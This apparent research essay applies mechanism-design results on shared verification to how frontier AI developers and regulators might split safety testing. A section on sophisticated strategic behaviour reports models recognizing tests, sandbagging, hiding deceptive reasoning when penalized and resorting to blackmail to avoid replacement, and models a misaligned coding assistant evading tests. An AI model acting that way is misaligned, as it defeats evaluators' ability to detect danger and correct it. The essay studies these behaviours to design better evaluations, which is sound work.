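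The split saves the lender more when the borrower needs a reward to stay honest. Suppose a borrower will lie unless it comes out 0.1875 ahead. A lender working alone could provide this through refunds after its own searches, spending 0.50 on searches and 0.1875 on refunds, for a total of 0.6875. If the lender instead induces the efficient effort of 0.5 from the borrower, the borrower's evidence rent is 0.1875 and the lender's outlay is 0.50. The borrower is no better off than with refunds, so the lender keeps the entire saving in search costs.

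This advantage depends on the agent handing over its payment before it looks for proof. Kattwinkel and Preusser also consider an agent that can search first and then decide what to hand over. A developer that tests its model before making any claim about it is in this position. If the search fails, the agent no longer expects a reward for proof, so the threat of losing that reward can't keep it honest. They conjecture that the principal would then keep the agent's effort inefficiently low wherever the principal itself searches. In this example, the agent's effort would be 0.31 rather than 0.5.

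### Audits threatened and audits carried out

The relief clause halves the number of audits the lender carries out but leaves the number it threatens unchanged, because every borrower that defaults without proof is still certain to be audited. If the lender dropped the threat, a borrower with 20 could hand over 5, present no proof and keep the other 15. The lender must therefore be able to audit even when honest borrowers always prove their case and no audits take place.

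The same is true of less thorough audits. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, work out the case in which only the principal can search. If each agent would lose the same amount by lying in both versions of the model, the principal needs the same threat in both, except after the larger payments. The formula for that threat, (λ(z) − y) / (z − y), doesn't include the effort of honest agents, because only liars need deterring and a liar never looks for proof. With a threat of 0.5 and an agent effort of 0.31, the principal therefore searches at half strength in both versions, but does so in 69% of cases when agents can search too, instead of in all of them.

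At larger surpluses the agent's proof can lower the threat as well. There, a principal working alone would have to start paying refunds without proof, which attract liars. To keep an agent with surplus z from claiming y, it then needs a threat of at least

(λ(z) − λ(y)) / (z + τ)

where λ is again the smallest loss that an agent could expect from lying and τ is the principal's funds. An agent that can earn an evidence rent needs less of this refund, so its rent comes off the top of the fraction. The effect is small when funds are large. With funds of 10 and a potential liar holding 20, an evidence rent of 0.1875 lowers the threat by at most 0.6 percentage points.

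A principal that redesigned the whole contract might also change its threats. When agents often supply the proof, the principal carries out its threats less often, so tougher threats cost less. But paying for proof can be a cheaper way to keep richer agents honest, which is a reason to threaten less. Which effect is stronger depends on the costs and on how common each level of surplus is.

Whether fewer audits save money depends on how the principal pays for them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) separates the case where each audit has a price from the case where audits count against a fixed budget. One example is the American Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays only people who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets and can check only a fraction of the claims. If some applicants proved their own case, an agency that pays per audit would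 spend less. An agency with a fixed budget would spend the same but could check more of the other applicants, so it would gain assurance instead of saving effort.

Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal that must fix its auditing capacity in advance, like a government body with a set number of auditors on its payroll. The principal can check some agents perfectly at no further cost, but never all of them. Brzustowski and Erlanson show that the difference between fixed capacity and paying per audit disappears as the number of agents grows.

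The relief clause lets the lender cut a larger share of its audit capacity when more borrowers default. With a single defaulting borrower, the lender needs the capacity for one full audit and leaves it idle half the time. With 30, it expects to do 15 audits but needs capacity for 21 to be 99% sure of having enough. With 1,000, it needs capacity for about 540, only slightly more than the 500 it expects to do. These figures assume that the borrowers' searches succeed or fail independently. If one obstacle makes many searches fail at once, the lender needs more capacity. An evaluator that deals with a handful of frontier developers is near the small end of this range, so proof from the developers would save it computing and other costs that arise only when it runs a test, but would let it cut few staff.

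Too little audit capacity also does harm that the audit budget doesn't include. Brzustowski and Erlanson give the example of a regulator that hands out carbon permits to firms and can't check all their claims about what they need. In the best scheme, a firm that asks for more than a basic allowance gets its full request only if an audit confirms it. An honest firm that the regulator doesn't audit gets less than it would if the regulator knew its true needs.

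### When both parties check at once

So far, the principal has waited to see whether the agent finds proof before deciding whether to search. Kattwinkel and Preusser also consider the case where the two can't coordinate this way, for example because they meet only when the agent makes its payment and again in court, where each presents what it has found. The principal must then search every time, so its expected audit cost changes from (1 − e_A) × c_P(e_P) to c_P(e_P).

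In the debt example, the audit now costs the lender 2 whatever the borrower does. If the lender kept offering a relief of 0.5, its outlay would be 2.25, compared with 2 without the relief, and the total cost of checking would be 2.0625. Half the time, both parties would prove the same thing. The lender would do best to drop the relief and return to the plain debt contract. The same is true in the half-strength search, where keeping the relief of 0.125 would raise the lender's outlay from 0.50 to 0.54.

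The agent's proof can still help keep rich agents honest, but it is an inefficient way to do so. The agent's evidence rent is three times its search cost, so the principal gives up 4/3 units for each unit it leaves with the agent, compared with exactly 1 when it gives a refund after its own search. The principal therefore has a reason to use the agent's proof only where it can't raise that refund any further. Kattwinkel and Preusser conjecture that agents with low surpluses would then make no effort, and that effort would rise and then fall as surplus increases further. A computed example with different cost functions follows this pattern.

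*Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2023) finds another advantage of checking in sequence. In its model, a principal has one thing to give away. For example, a university has a job slot that several departments want, and each department must pay to find out and prove how much good it would do with the slot. If four equally promising departments all search at once, each has a 25% chance of winning, so searching isn't worthwhile if it costs 30% of the slot's value. Under the best scheme, the university asks departments one at a time in random order, without telling them their place in the queue, and stops at the first one to meet a set standard. If each has an even chance of meeting it, the university asks fewer than two of the four departments on average, and a department that is asked has a 53% chance of winning, which makes the search worth its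 cost.

In the model that Ben-Porath and colleagues use, asking one agent after another takes no time. In practice, the second search can't start until the first has ended. Suppose each search in the debt example takes a month. A lender that audits alone finishes in one month, but under the relief clause it waits a month and a half on average, because in half of cases it starts its audit only after the borrower's search has failed. With the relief at 0.5, the clause saves the lender 0.75, so the lender comes out ahead only if a month's delay costs it less than 1.5.

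## Which of the theorem's assumptions hold for frontier models?

Kattwinkel and Preusser wrote their model for taxes, loans and public contracts, where the agent hides money and the principal takes money. For a frontier model, the surplus is the value of release, which a regulator can take away by blocking the release. The advance payment corresponds to an opening disclosure of the hazards the developer knows about. A transcript of dangerous behaviour proves that a model has at least that hazard, just as the advance payment proves a minimum surplus. The refunds correspond to faster approval or lighter follow-up after release.

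### What the translation loses

The theorem assumes that two parties divide a surplus, which doesn't describe safety. In the theorem, the size of the surplus determines both what an agent can gain by lying and what it loses if caught. With a frontier model, these amounts are separate. Suppose a release is worth 100 to the developer, and disclosing a certain hazard would lead to delays and extra safeguards that cost it 20. The regulator blocks the release if it finds a concealed hazard. A search that succeeds one time in five is enough to deter concealment, because an honest developer keeps 80, while a dishonest one keeps 100 four times in five, which also averages 80. If the release is worth only 25, the honest developer keeps 5, and the search has to succeed four times in five. The threat of a search can still deter concealment, but how thorough the search must be depends on the model's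 commercial value as well as on the disclosure. The theorem's five intervals depend only on the size of the surplus, so they have no clear counterpart here.

A lender keeps any surplus it seizes, whereas a regulator that blocks a release gains no money, and the public loses whatever good the model would have done.

This difference also affects how much testing the regulator should want from the developer. A lender asks the borrower for less than the efficient effort because it pays for every reward itself. If the developer's reward is the earlier release of a model that really is safe, the regulator and the public may lose nothing by granting it. A regulator that cares about total effort would then ask for the efficient amount. In the debt example with certain audits, this would raise the agent's effort from 0.5 to 0.79 and lower the total cost of checking from 1.06 to 0.81. Sharing verification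 between the regulator and the developer could therefore save more effort than sharing does under the lender's best terms.

### What a developer knows before it tests

A borrower knows what it has earned before anyone audits it, but when training ends, a developer doesn't know everything its model can do and finds out mostly by testing. Because it has seen the training data and earlier versions of the model, it can guess better than an outsider. In Escobar and Zhang's *Delegating learning* (2021), the agent lacks even this initial advantage. It starts as uninformed as the principal and learns in private, so it comes to know more only by doing the work itself.

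*Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) studies a buyer who must choose between two actions, where the right choice depends on which of two states is true. An expert starts with a private guess about the state, reports how likely each one seems, and then picks one to investigate. If that state is the true one, the search finds conclusive proof with a probability equal to the expert's effort. The expert can withhold proof but can't invent it.

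Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe. If it looks for proof of danger with an effort of 0.5, it succeeds 5% of the time. Each success stops a dangerous release, so the chance of a wrong decision falls from 10% to 5%. If it looks for proof of safety with the same effort, it succeeds 45% of the time, but the decision stays the same either way. After a failed search the model is still 82% likely to be safe, so a regulator that considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, as Zou's buyer does, would still allow the release. This regulator would refuse after a failed search only if the effort were above about 0.89. A regulator that fears a dangerous release more than a needless refusal would refuse at lower efforts.

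An expert paid for proof prefers the search that is more likely to succeed, which in this example is the less useful one. Zou finds that the best contract pays only for proof, and pays the same amount whatever the expert first reported. If searching takes little effort, the contract rewards proof of either state equally. If searching takes a lot of effort, it rewards proof of only one state, which leads some experts to look for evidence against their own first guess.

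Zou's expert doesn't care what the buyer decides, which describes an evaluator working for a fee better than a developer waiting to release a model. An agent that does care may prefer not to learn the truth. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) recounts a 1985 result by Matthews and Postlewaite about an uninformed agent who could take a fully revealing test. If disclosure is voluntary, the agent takes the test and discloses the result, because others would assume that silence hides a bad one. Under mandatory disclosure, others can infer from silence only that there was no test, so the agent doesn't take it. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) similarly finds that the party receiving evidence is always better off if it can't watch the other party gather it. Requiring developers to publish every result could therefore reduce testing, unless the regulator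 also required a minimum amount.

### Developers test before they disclose

In the theorem, the agent makes its claim before it searches for evidence. Developers usually search first, testing a model during training and again before release, so they already know what evidence they have when they make their claims.

Kattwinkel and Preusser discuss this order but don't solve for the best contract. The half-strength search from the debt example shows what this order would cost the lender. The borrower will lie unless honesty leaves it 0.1875 ahead. If it hands over its money first, a reward of 0.5 for proof is just enough to keep it honest.

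If the borrower searches first and finds nothing, it would earn nothing under the same contract by being honest, but would still earn 0.1875 by lying. To keep such a borrower honest, the lender has to leave it 0.1875, for example by refunding 0.375 whenever the lender's own search confirms the borrower's payment. A borrower with proof must get 0.1875 plus a bonus, or it would have no reason to search. Since the bonus no longer helps keep anyone honest, the lender pays it only to save on audits, and cuts it from 0.5 to 0.125.

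| Who searches, and when | Borrower's effort | Total cost of checking | Lender's outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Borrower claims, then searches | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Borrower searches, then claims | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

In these figures, the lender's threat of a search stays constant. Sharing now cuts the total cost by 30%, instead of 37.5%, compared with a lender that searches alone. The lender loses more from the change of order, giving up over a third of its gain from sharing.

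In Kattwinkel and Preusser's conjecture, the agent's effort is inefficiently low, and both its effort and the principal's fall steadily as the agent's surplus rises. The two intervals in which the agent searches harder as its surplus grows would disappear, because in those intervals the principal uses the reward for proof to keep the agent honest.

Developers' tests would therefore still replace some of a regulator's own tests. But the regulator would need another way to get honest disclosures from developers whose tests had produced no proof, because these developers have the most reason to keep quiet.

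Kattwinkel and Preusser also describe situations in which the agent can't profit from searching early. In one, the evidence shows the gap between the agent's payment and its true surplus. Evidence gathered before any payment would show the gap between zero and the true surplus, so the principal could recognize it and refuse to reward it. In another, the principal controls when the search can start. For example, a citizen may have to ask the tax authority what counts as documentation before collecting any. In a third, no evidence can exist before a certain date, as when an entrepreneur can't document a year's profits until the year is over.

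A regulator of frontier models could copy the tax authority by keeping the tasks and pass marks of its official tests secret until the developer has filed its disclosure. The developer would then run those tests and be rewarded only for them. Setting a date for the disclosure looks less promising. A regulator could demand it on the day training ends, when the final version of the model first exists, but by then the developer will have tested nearly identical versions and will have a good idea of how the official tests will turn out.

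Making the developer disclose first also conflicts with the assumption that the agent knows the truth. A borrower can declare its earnings before gathering any proof, but a developer has little to declare until it has tested its model. It would have to test informally, file its disclosure and then run the official tests, repeating some of the work. In the example, disclosing first lowers the total checking effort by only 0.04. If the repeated tests take more effort than that, the two parties would spend less effort in total by keeping the current order.

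### Rewards without money

The theorem's principal pays the agent for supplying proof, but safety regulators often can't. *Delegating Experiments* (Wittbrodt and Yoder, 2025) gives the example of the American drug regulator, the FDA, which can't pay drug companies or lower its threshold for approval.

Faster approval is the most natural substitute. Under sequential checking, the developer gets it automatically, since a regulator that accepts the developer's proof skips its own tests. But the regulator can't easily set the size of this reward, which depends on how much the developer values the time saved. Releasing a frontier model a month earlier may be worth far more to the developer than a month of testing costs the evaluator, in which case the developer would test more than is efficient. Faster approval also can't reward an honest developer whose claim the regulator has confirmed by its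 own search, because the search has already taken the time that would have been saved. In the theorem, refunds after such a confirmation provide much of the incentive for agents with larger surpluses to be honest.

Fewer checks after release can reward a developer whichever party found the proof, but they reduce assurance because a problem is more likely to go undetected. The effort they save therefore doesn't count as a saving at a fixed level of assurance. A cash refund, by contrast, doesn't change how much the state knows.

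*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses market access as the reward. An AI provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets the highest price it may charge according to how its model performs in tests. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider can expect to earn back its fee only if it complies. Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

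Rules with several requirements often fail this condition. Suppose a rule allows dangerous answers to at most 3% of biology requests and 3% of hacking requests. One model gives dangerous answers to 5% of the biology requests and none of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random gets 2.5% on both measures and passes without improving either model. Even where the condition holds, the licences only sort providers and don't determine how much of the testing each party should do.

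### When the regulator can only approve or refuse

Some regulators can only approve or reject a request. *Costless Information and Costly Verification* (Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2019) studies a principal in this position, facing an agent who always wants approval. The principal can learn the truth exactly at a cost c. It also has a free private signal, which tends to be more favourable when the truth is more favourable. For example, an employer has a candidate's references, and a competition authority knows the industry in which two firms want to merge. For a frontier model, the signal might be the safety record of a similar model already in use.

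The best rule has a cut-off. If the signal is above it, the principal approves without checking. If the signal is below it, the principal refuses but lets the agent appeal. It checks every appeal, and approves if what it finds makes approval worth more than the check cost. Writing v for the value of approval to the principal and s for the signal, the principal approves outright when

E[v | s] > E[max(v − c, 0) | s].

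The left side is the average value of approving everyone with that signal, and the right side is the average value of approving only those worth the effort of a check, minus that effort.

Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 10 to the public, releasing a dangerous one costs the public 40, and a check costs 2. If a model is 90% likely to be safe given the signal, approving it outright is worth 5 on average. If the regulator refuses and waits for an appeal, each safe model brings 8 after the cost of the check, for an average of 7.2. The regulator should therefore refuse at first. Outright approval is better only when the model is more than about 95% likely to be safe.

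This calculation assumes that developers of dangerous models don't appeal, although in the theory they lose nothing by making a hopeless appeal. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle solve this by having the principal approve a tiny share of the cases in which nobody appeals, so that an agent that would fail the check does better by not appealing. A regulator could hardly do the same, because it would have to approve some dangerous models. But supporting a test takes staff time, which would probably discourage developers from making hopeless appeals.

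Kattwinkel and Knoepfle show that a regulator can't get by with fewer checks by keeping its signal secret, and use a court to explain why. Half the defendants are guilty, and the pretrial evidence is right two times in three. Suppose the court wants to acquit all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. If defendants know what the evidence suggests, the court has to try half of those who plead not guilty. If they don't know, it can try three quarters of those who plead not guilty when the evidence suggests guilt, and none when it suggests innocence. In this example, secrecy halves the number of trials and still deters the guilty from pleading not guilty, because they expect the evidence to point to them.

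However, the court can disclose the evidence and still avoid the same number of trials if it changes which guilty defendants it acquits. It acquits all of those whom the evidence favours and a quarter of the rest, which is still half of the guilty overall. A guilty defendant who knows the evidence then has nothing to gain by pleading not guilty. Similarly, a regulator could publish the information behind its first decision without testing more.

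Secrecy does help when the signal suggests that the agent's project is good but also makes approving it less valuable. For instance, if a regulator learns that a rival's model has turned out well, the new model is probably good too, but the public needs it less.

In Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's model, the free signal saves the principal some checks, but the agent (here, the developer) does no testing because it cannot produce proof. Even if it could, it would have little reason to. An honest agent that appeals is certain to be checked and to pass, so its own proof would only save it time. The reward is the same whoever supplies the proof, so the bonus that motivates the agent's effort in the theorem is zero.

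The regulator could create a bonus by checking only some appeals. If it checked half and refused the rest, proof would raise an honest developer's chance of approval from 50% to 100%. The developer would then have a strong reason to test, but some safe models would stay off the market because neither party had found proof.

In Wittbrodt and Yoder's model, the agent does the testing, and the regulator can't promise approval but can decide which experiments are acceptable. If the regulator offers a menu of experiments, it can learn some of what the agent privately knows from the one the agent chooses. Control over the choice of tests can therefore partly replace the payments in the theorem.

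### Penalties, concealment and repeated tests

The theorem's principal can take only what the agent has handed over or what evidence has revealed. A regulator with power over release can also withhold approval without proving anything, and the developer then loses the whole value of the release. This makes concealment less profitable, so fewer searches are enough to deter it. The regulator's position is weaker after release, because a developer can't recall published model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the harm may exceed everything the developer owns.

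Kattwinkel and Preusser also assume that the agent can hide evidence but can't forge it. There is good reason to expect developers to hide evidence. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites research on sellers who disclose selectively, delay bad news or make their products harder to understand. The theorem allows for this, because an agent that presents nothing earns no reward for proof and faces a search. Forgery would do more damage, and a developer could come close to it without inventing results. It could put little effort into prompting the model and then truthfully report that the model failed the task. If the regulator accepted this as proof, it would reward weak testing and skip the search that might have exposed it. The regulator therefore has to spend some effort authenticating the developer's evidence. In the debt example with certain audits, each proof saves the lender an audit costing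 2 but earns the borrower a reward of 0.5, so rewarding proof is worthwhile only if authenticating it costs less than 1.5.

Finally, the theorem gives each party one attempt at finding proof. Allowing more attempts changes little as long as the evidence is conclusive. For example, three attempts that each succeed a fifth of the time are equivalent to one attempt that succeeds about 49% of the time. The proof also covers contracts with any number of rounds of communication, but the theorem doesn't cover parties changing what they do after seeing early results.

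*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) studies an agent that tests over time and can give up. Under the best rule, the approval threshold falls as testing goes on, which gives a discouraged agent a reason to continue. An agent with private information may be able to choose a fast track, where the threshold starts low and jumps when the track expires. A regulator worried about catastrophic misuse would probably not want to lower its standard of evidence just because testing has taken a long time.

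Developers also return to the regulator with new models, often within months. If the regulator discovers that a developer concealed a hazard in one model, it can test the next one more thoroughly and take longer to approve it. The prospect of future approvals could therefore replace some of the missing payments.

The table leaves out two further assumptions, that evidence is conclusive and that the principal can commit.

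| Assumption | Status for frontier models | Consequence for the result |
|---|---|---|
| The parties divide a sum of money | Fails, because blocking a release destroys value instead of transferring it | The five intervals have no clear counterpart, but the regulator has less reason to hold down the developer's effort |
| The agent knows the truth | Holds in part, since developers guess better than outsiders but learn mostly by testing | A developer may avoid some tests, and an expert paid for proof may choose tests that are easy to pass |
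| Evidence comes after the claim | Usually fails, though a regulator could keep its official tests secret until the developer has disclosed | The reward for proof no longer encourages honest disclosure, and sharing saves less effort |
| Payments can depend on who supplied the proof | Holds in part through faster approval, and fails if the regulator checks every appeal | Without a bonus for its own proof, the developer has little reason to search |
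| Penalties can't exceed what has been revealed | Fails if the regulator can block the release | Fewer searches deter concealment, but safe models without proof may stay off the market |
| Evidence can be hidden but not forged | Hiding is possible, and weak tests can pass for proof | Authenticating the developer's evidence uses up part of the saving |
| There is one round | Fails, because testing continues and developers return with new models | Future approvals can replace some payments, but the theorem doesn't show how to divide the work over time |

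## What if neither party's tests can settle the question?

In the debt example, the borrower's proof settles the question. Proof that a frontier model is dangerous also settles it, but when testers find nothing, they can only conclude that the model is less likely to be dangerous.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability because no test covers it, or because the testers fail to bring it out (weak elicitation). Even small gaps add up. If the tests cover four fifths of dangerous abilities, and testers bring out a covered ability seven times in eight, they will miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time.

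More testing narrows these gaps as long as the model behaves in tests as it does in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced models may not. A model could recognize a test and behave well only there, or it could sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly at a dangerous task. It could do either without being conscious or having real desires. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran software that detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. In an experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers measured copying speed in certain episodes to weed out fast copiers, but the programs evolved to copy quickly in all the others.

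Language models showed signs of this in 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent the model's release. In its written reasoning, it planned to get some answers wrong, but then decided that the test was probably about its ethics and answered correctly. When OpenAI penalized a reasoning model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the reasoning and continued the bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues also cite a test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it believed another model would replace it. A model that does this to stay in use might also try to look safe.

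They illustrate the problem with a coding assistant. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned, which here means it would write insecure code on purpose. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the model only if none produces insecure code. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. If a misaligned model wrote insecure code at random 1% of the time, its chance of passing every test would be less than 1 in 20,000, so passing would almost rule out misalignment.

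If a misaligned model can recognize every test, it passes as reliably as an aligned one, and the chance of misalignment stays at 50%. If it recognizes 99% of the tests, only ten can reveal anything, and a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only to 47.5%. Even a model that can't recognize tests could misbehave rarely enough to have a good chance of passing. To get as much insecure code into use as possible, it would write some in about one of every 1,000 tasks. It would then pass all the tests 37% of the time, and a clean record would leave a 27% chance of misalignment. The tests would still help, since customers would receive insecure code about 10 times instead of 100.

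### What a second clean result adds

Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that an evaluation misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 30 of those pass along with the 900 safe ones. After one clean result, the chance that a model is dangerous is 30 in 930, or 3.2%.

If the external evaluator then runs a test with the same miss rate, the result depends on whether it tends to miss the same models as the developer. A correlation of 0 means that the two parties' misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same models. For two checkers that each miss a share m of dangerous models, with correlation ρ, the formula in Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, becomes

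probability that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

| Clean results | Dangerous models that pass | Remaining chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100% | 10% |
| Developer only | 30% | 3.2% |
| Both, correlation 0 | 9% | 1.0% |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 19.5% | 2.1% |
| Both, correlation 1 | 30% | 3.2% |

Sequential checking saves much less here than in the theorem. In the debt example, the borrower's proof spared the lender half its audits. Here the developer's test finds danger in 7% of all models, and the evaluator can skip those. If the regulator insists on a remaining risk of at most 2%, the evaluator has to test the other 93%. If the regulator accepts 4%, the developer's clean result is enough and the evaluator doesn't have to test any models.

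A regulator without a fixed limit would compare the cost of the evaluator's test with the harm it might prevent. After the developer's clean result, an independent test has a 2.3% chance of stopping a dangerous release, so it is worth running if the harm from such a release is more than about 44 times the cost of the test. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to 1.1% and the harm has to be about 89 times the cost. The regulator in the previous section put the harm at 40 and the cost of a check at 2, a ratio of only 20, so it would stop after the developer's test. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the harm is probably many thousands of times the cost, so the evaluator should still test.

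The evaluator's test doesn't have to be as thorough as the developer's. An independent test can miss up to 61% of dangerous models and still bring the remaining risk down to 2%. A test that misses only 30% leaves the risk slightly above 2% if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's.

False alarms can even make a second check harmful. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis of two checks in a row, where the later check misses exactly what the earlier one missed and also stops some items that are fine. If the later check wrongly stops 5% of the safe models, 855 safe models and the same 30 dangerous ones get through, and the share of dangerous models among those released rises from 3.2% to 3.4%.

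### How often checkers miss the same things

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested an approach that software engineers had hoped would make systems reliable, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the 27 versions, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

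Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that this can happen even when the versions have no code in common, because some inputs are hard for everyone. The same could be true of dangerous abilities. Suppose half of them are easy to find, with each party missing 10%, and half are hard, with each party missing 50%. Each party still misses 30% overall. But even if the two work separately, 13% of the dangerous models get past both of them instead of 9%, a correlation of about 0.19 between their misses.

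More recent evidence comes from AI judges, language models that grade the output of other models. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine such judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes. The original study is Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave the judges 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Across all pairs of judges, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

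9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel got 72.0% right and its best member 71.8%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

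Kohli found a similar figure, between 1.9 and 2.5 independent votes, with other prompts, two other sets of sentences and a task of choosing the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a different panel of ten openly available models and found 3.5 independent votes.

None of these tasks is a safety evaluation, and people also disagree about some of the sentence pairs, so "wrong" sometimes means only that a judge disagreed with the majority. If the correlation of 0.39 did carry over to the example above, 17% of dangerous models would get past both the developer and the evaluator, and a model that passed both tests would still have a 1.9% chance of being dangerous. I would not rely on the 0.39 figure, but it was at least measured, and nobody has measured the correlation for developers and their evaluators.

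### What makes a second check different

Ghanem and Al-Bander model audits the way reliability engineers have long modeled a backup that can fail together with the system it backs up. The model assumes that a shared cause sometimes makes both parties miss a problem, and that otherwise each misses it independently. In the running example, the correlation would be 0.5 if a shared cause hid the danger from both parties 18% of the time and each party missed it in 15% of the remaining cases. Adding more evaluators with the same weakness could never bring the remaining risk below 1.9%, whereas a single evaluator without that weakness, but with the same 30% miss rate, would bring it to 1.0%. The 18% is an assumption, and Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that nobody has yet measured how often a shared cause hides problems from both parties in audits of AI agents.

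An evaluator from another organization can fail for the same reason as the developer if both use the same methods. For example, if a model recognizes the developer's test prompts, it may well recognize the evaluator's too. An evaluator that trains the model further on the dangerous task, or examines its internal workings, has a better chance of finding what prompting missed. An uplift study can also fail where prompting succeeds, or the other way around, because its result depends on what novices manage to do with the model's help.

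Shared tools also cause both parties to miss the same problems. If both run the model in the same agent software, one bug can stop it from completing a task in both tests. If both use an AI judge to read the transcripts, they may overlook the same warning signs. Switching to another company's judge may not help much, because the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors in Kohli's study were all made up of judges from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not get rid of shared errors.

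People seem to differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes on the same sentences. A virologist who reads the transcripts also shares no software with an AI judge, though both may find the same cases hard.

An evaluator with limited access may only be able to run a weaker version of the developer's tests, which would miss everything the developer missed and more. If the evaluator has a modified model that doesn't refuse, or permission to train the model further, it can try things the developer didn't.

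Building separate tools takes more effort than using the developer's, but the evaluator may then need only a smaller test. If its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the developer's test, a test that misses 30% of dangerous models adds no more than an independent test that misses 65%. An evaluator with only a week should therefore probably spend it on something the developer hasn't tried. Rerunning a sample of the developer's tests can expose false reporting, but it won't find what those tests miss.

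### Imperfect checks in economic theory

Economists have studied checks that sometimes fail, though mostly with only one party checking. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) considers a principal that bases a decision on several agents' reports and can spend resources to verify them. A check that contradicts a report shows that the agent lied, but one that agrees with it could mean either that the agent was honest or that the check failed. As checks fail more often, the best decision rule gives any one agent less influence, and may treat a range of extreme reports alike. A regulator following this logic would give less weight to a developer's strongest claims of safety.

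*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) describes a principal who hears an agent's claim and then chooses a pass–fail test. The agent can always fail on purpose without the principal knowing, so the principal can reward an ability but not the lack of one. If a regulator gave a research licence only to models that pass a virology test, models without the ability couldn't get it. But if it allowed release only for models that fail the test, a developer with a capable model could make it fail. Tests for dangerous abilities have this problem. Ball and Kattwinkel note that it goes away when the agent has no control over the score, which is a reason for an external evaluator to run such tests itself. That stops the developer from failing the test on purpose, but it doesn't stop the model from sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

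Imperfect tests can still be valuable. Ball and Kattwinkel analyse a seller who can partly verify how much a buyer values a good, where small lies are harder to detect than large ones. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to make, a seller without tests does best to charge everyone 0.5, and earns 0.25 on average. If the seller has tests that a buyer who understates its value by 0.2 passes 37% of the time, it can charge 0.34 to a buyer with a value of 0.5 and 0.80 to one with a value of 1, and earns 0.36. With perfect tests it would earn 0.5, so the imperfect tests provide a little under half of the possible gain.

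The seller's tests never reject an honest buyer, and a buyer who fails one loses only the chance to buy. If the seller could punish failure as severely as it liked, even a test that misses some liars would deter lying almost as well as a perfect one. But a developer that believes its model is safe isn't lying, and no penalty will make it disclose a danger it hasn't found.

Khalfan (2023), in *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection*, studies an agent that has only a rough idea of the truth. The principal can't use payments but can inspect at a cost, and inspection reveals the truth exactly. When treating agents differently is worthwhile, the principal inspects every agent that reports good news and approves those whose results are good enough. It never inspects agents that report bad news, but approves a few of them to give them a reason to be candid. A safety regulator could hardly grant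 such approvals, or the similar ones in Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's rule. But without them, every developer would report good news, and the regulator would have to inspect all of them or none.

Kattwinkel and Preusser prove their theorem on the shared burden of proof only for conclusive evidence, and offer two conjectures about weaker kinds. In one, the agent's search uncovers a random part of whatever it has hidden. They expect the theorem to hold here too, because an honest agent has hidden nothing and a liar won't search. However, they assume that a liar's search would almost certainly uncover something, so finding nothing still proves honesty, whereas a clean evaluation does not.

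Their other conjecture concerns a principal whose own search may uncover only part of what the agent hid. If an agent can fairly easily pass as slightly poorer than it is, they expect the main temptation to be a small lie, rather than the large one in the theorem. A regulator would then worry most about developers that slightly understate what their models can do. We don't know whether the five intervals would remain under this change.

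*Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) allows the agent's evidence to be random. How to divide the work when both parties' evidence is inconclusive and their errors are correlated remains an open question. Ball and Kattwinkel also leave to future research how much a principal should invest in better tests.

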